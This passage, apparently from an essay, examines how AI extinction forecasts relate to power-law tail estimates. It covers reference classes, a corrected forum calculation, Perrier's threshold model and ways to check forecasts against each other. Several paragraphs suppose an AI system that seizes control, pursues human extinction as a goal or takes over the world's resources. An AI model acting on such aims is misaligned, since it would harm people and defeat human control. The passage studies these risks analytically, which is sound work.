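| A typical power law for wars | 0.60 | 0.008% |
| Steinhardt's rule for catastrophes | 1 | 0.00003% |

The bounds differ by a factor of about 9,000, and nothing about AI tells us which of the three histories to borrow from.

Freitas-Groff compared a wider range of classes. The table gives the weighted averages for fifty years.

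| Class | What was counted | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of other species that died out | 6.7% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Estimated chance of extinction per invention | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| AI incidents | Chance of 8 billion deaths | 0.07% |
| Other proposed extinction threats | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

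Freitas-Groff's starting estimate of the probability that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The figures for species and products are simple frequencies. The figure for inventions starts from a prior centred on 50% and lowers it because no past invention has caused extinction. Only the two lowest figures involve curves fitted to death tolls, so the case for a high estimate comes from analogies rather than extrapolated tails.

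Estimates based on analogies also depend heavily on which species are counted. About half of large animal species disappeared after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant example of a newly intelligent species, that suggests a 50% chance of extinction for the species that get displaced. Dividing that 50% among the eight living species of great ape gives 6%, and dividing it among some 450 species of primate gives 0.1%.

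### The reference-class objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such probabilities as a basis for policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that extinction caused by AI has no suitable reference class. They accept that suitability is a matter of degree, since past accidents are a good guide to a driver's risk and even unusual political events have some precedents. But they say the main uncertainties about AI are whether anyone will build a superintelligent system and whether people will lose control of it. In their view, animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and past accidents with many deaths provide no evidence about either question.

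Tail extrapolation works in the exceptional case of asteroids because the system is purely physical. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, can relate the energy of an impact to its frequency, and can estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. For AI, the unknowns concern technical progress and how people govern it.

Some argue that without a reference class or a reliable theory, forecasters can only guess. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median among people with a strong record of forecasting other events was 0.38%. Even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, the upper quartile of the experts' estimates was at least 100 times the lower quartile of these forecasters' estimates.

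Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good track record would show whom to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show which forecaster is better, and under another, about a trillion.

Much of that difficulty arises because the two forecasters predict different events, so luck affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill does. If both predicted the same events, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough to detect the difference, including about 1,000 for events with a probability below 1%. Researchers could therefore detect a habit of exaggerating ordinary rare risks, but they could not show that the same habit applies to extinction, because nobody would survive to score those forecasts.

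The best reply is that a government has to act on some view of the risk. If it does nothing because nobody can justify a number, it is acting as though the risk were small, and the lack of a reference class is no more evidence for a small number than for a large one. Freitas-Groff also defends using several imperfect classes, because comparing them shows which analogy a high or low estimate depends on.

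This justifies using judgement about AI risk, but not tail extrapolation. Narayanan and Kapoor can also answer that governments owe people a justification before imposing burdensome restrictions, such as a ban on releasing AI models openly. A disputed probability is a much better reason for light precautions than for burdensome ones.

Their later work focuses less on the dispute over numbers. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, and contrasts this with treating AI as something like a separate species. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) calls for a broad range of defences centred on society's resilience, and for evidence on whether AI will soon be able to improve itself. Such evidence would bear on the chance of losing control much more directly than a list of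 past disasters does.

### A 6% forecast and a 239% chance

In a discussion on an online forum, someone applied a war curve to a forecast about AI. One participant gave a 30% chance that AI causes human extinction and perhaps a 20% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years. Another multiplied the two to get a 6% chance of extinction within ten years and asked what this implied for smaller catastrophes.

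The second participant took an average exponent of 1.60 from published power laws for battle deaths. If that is the tail exponent, a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity has a chance of 0.1^1.60, or 2.5%, of killing everyone. The chance of losing at least 10% of the population would then be

6% / 2.5% = 239%,

which is impossible for a probability.

But 1.60 is a density exponent. It is the average of estimates between 1.35 and 1.74 from six papers and a book, and the review that collected them defines the exponent through the probability density. The review also states that the mean is infinite for exponents below 2, which is true of density exponents but not of tail exponents. The tail exponent is lower by one, so the correct calculation is

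0.1^0.60 = 25%, and 6% / 25% = 24%.

Braumoeller's figures for wars show how much the probability of an extreme catastrophe depends on the tail exponent. He gave any one war a 1 in 200 chance of becoming twice as deadly as the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people. With a tail exponent of 1.60, the chance of killing 8 billion people would be less than one in a million.

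The 239% obtained with the wrong exponent would make sense as an average of 2.39 catastrophes per decade, if more than one could occur in a decade. The chance of at least one would then be about 91%. With the right exponent, it would be about 21%.

After the correction, the result is no longer impossible, but the disagreement remains. The first participant put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills about 10% of humanity at roughly 1 in 1,000, and thought a superintelligent AI would kill either everyone or no one. On that view, the chance of losing at least 10% of the population is barely above 6%, far below 24%.

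The second participant replied that real tails usually fall faster than a power law at the extreme, so the power law should overstate the risk of extinction. That is a reason to doubt the 6% figure, but only if such a curve applies to an AI catastrophe.

### All or nothing

The chance of losing at least 10% of humanity cannot be lower than the chance of losing everyone, but probability theory does not determine the gap between them. A tail exponent of 0.60 implies about three catastrophes that kill at least 10% of humanity but not everyone for each one that kills everyone. The first participant's figures imply one such catastrophe for every 60 that kill everyone. The disagreement is about this ratio, and past wars are evidence about it only if AI catastrophes grow and end as wars do.

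There are reasons to expect a low ratio. Wars often end because armies are exhausted or governments make peace, but an AI system that regarded people as a threat to its plans would have reason to continue until nobody could resist. Freitas-Groff similarly argues that killing everyone is difficult to do by accident but more likely for something that pursues it as a goal. A process that copies itself could also keep growing until it runs out of resources. Such a catastrophe would be a dragon king, an extreme event with a mechanism of its own, so its frequency could not be estimated from smaller AI accidents.

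Several routes to AI catastrophe could stop short of killing everyone. An AI system might try to seize control before it was capable enough, and people might shut it down after millions of deaths. Governments could use AI in a war that kills a large part of humanity and then ends. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more concerned about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill others than about AI killing everyone. Harm of that kind could occur at many scales.

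A strict all-or-nothing view therefore seems too confident. If attempts that failed after killing a tenth of humanity were as common as attempts that killed everyone, a 6% chance of extinction would go with a 12% chance of losing at least a tenth, which is still only half of what the war curve implies.

Deaths may also be the wrong scale, because an AI system could take control of the world's resources while most people stay alive. A curve fitted to death tolls would miss that outcome. Freitas-Groff found that the same kinds of analogy suggest AGI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources that people now have, much higher than the estimates for extinction.

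### Perrier's threshold model

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a mechanism that could connect a sudden jump to a heavy tail. The mechanism uses catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how gradual changes can cause abrupt ones. For example, a ball resting in a shallow dip stays there as the surface slowly tilts, until the dip disappears and the ball rolls away.

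In the model, a control parameter k varies at random. It might be the computing power used for training, or the intensity of attacks on an AI system. While k is below a threshold K, the system stays in a safe state and causes no damage. Above K, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a new state and causes damage Y, which depends on how extreme that state is.

A heavy tail follows if damage is greatest just past the threshold. Suppose that it grows without limit as k approaches K from above, in proportion to (k − K)^(−b). For damage to exceed some large y, k then has to land within a distance of K proportional to y^(−1/b). If k is about equally likely to land anywhere near K, then

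P(Y > y) ∝ y^(−1/b),

which is a power law with ξ = b. With b = 1, ten times the damage requires landing ten times closer to the threshold, which is ten times less likely. The distribution of k hardly matters, as long as k can land near K. But in this version, damage falls as k moves further beyond the threshold, which is hard to believe if k measures computing power.

Perrier's own example does not meet the assumption in the paper's theorem that damage becomes unlimited near the threshold. The example is a fold, a standard form in which the distance to the new state grows as the square root of k − K. Damage is therefore close to zero just past the threshold and becomes very large only when k is far beyond K. If damage is the square of the distance, it is proportional to k − K and has the same tail as k, so crossing the threshold does not make the tail heavy. Damage has a thin tail if k follows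 a bell curve, and a power-law tail only if k already has one.

Crossing the threshold can also cause a jump to a state with a fixed amount of damage. That damage then occurs either in full or not at all, and its probability is the chance that k exceeds K. So a threshold can produce a power law, a thin tail or no gradual tail at all, depending on what happens beyond it.

Getting a probability from the model requires knowing what k measures, how it varies, where K lies and how damage depends on both. There are no data on any of these, and Perrier says even the meaning of k is debated. Researchers could try to learn how systems behave as they approach a threshold, but they would still have to assume how much damage occurs beyond it. If someone identified such a parameter, keeping it well below K would be a sensible precaution even without a probability.

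### Checking forecasts against each other

Tail methods cannot supply a probability of an AI catastrophe, but they can show what a forecast of one implies. The table divides four forecasts of human extinction caused by AI by 0.25, as a tail exponent of 0.60 would require. The first two come from the 2022 tournament. Franzen reports the third, by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gives the fourth in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

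| Forecaster | Chance of extinction | Implied chance of losing at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Median skilled forecaster, by 2100 | 0.38% | 1.5% |
| Median AI expert, by 2100 | 3% | 12% |
| Hubinger, within ten years | over 10% | over 40% |
| Irving, no date given | about 50% | about 200% |

If Irving's estimate refers to a single catastrophe, it cannot come from such a curve, because these curves cannot produce an extinction forecast above 25%. The estimate could still be right, but Irving must expect an AI catastrophe to be closer to all-or-nothing than a war is, and a critic should ask why.

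The same check works at smaller sizes. With a tail exponent of 0.60, events that kill at least 0.1% of humanity, or 8 million people, are 63 times as frequent as events that kill everyone. A 6% chance of extinction per decade would therefore imply nearly four AI catastrophes of at least that size per decade. None has occurred, and the chance of that would have been about 2% if the rate had been that high over the past ten years. Anyone who forecasts 6% for the next ten years must therefore expect the rate to rise sharply, reject the use of this curve for AI catastrophes, or both.

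Forecasts would be more useful if they always gave two probabilities, one for losing everyone and one for losing at least a tenth of people. A forecaster who says 10% and 12% assumes a tail exponent of about 0.08, since 12/10 = 10^0.08, while one who says 10% and 40% assumes 0.60. They agree about extinction but disagree about how often an AI catastrophe would stop before killing everyone. That depends on how AI systems might fail and how people would respond. Smaller failures could provide evidence about this in time to be useful, which they could not do for the extinction forecast itself.
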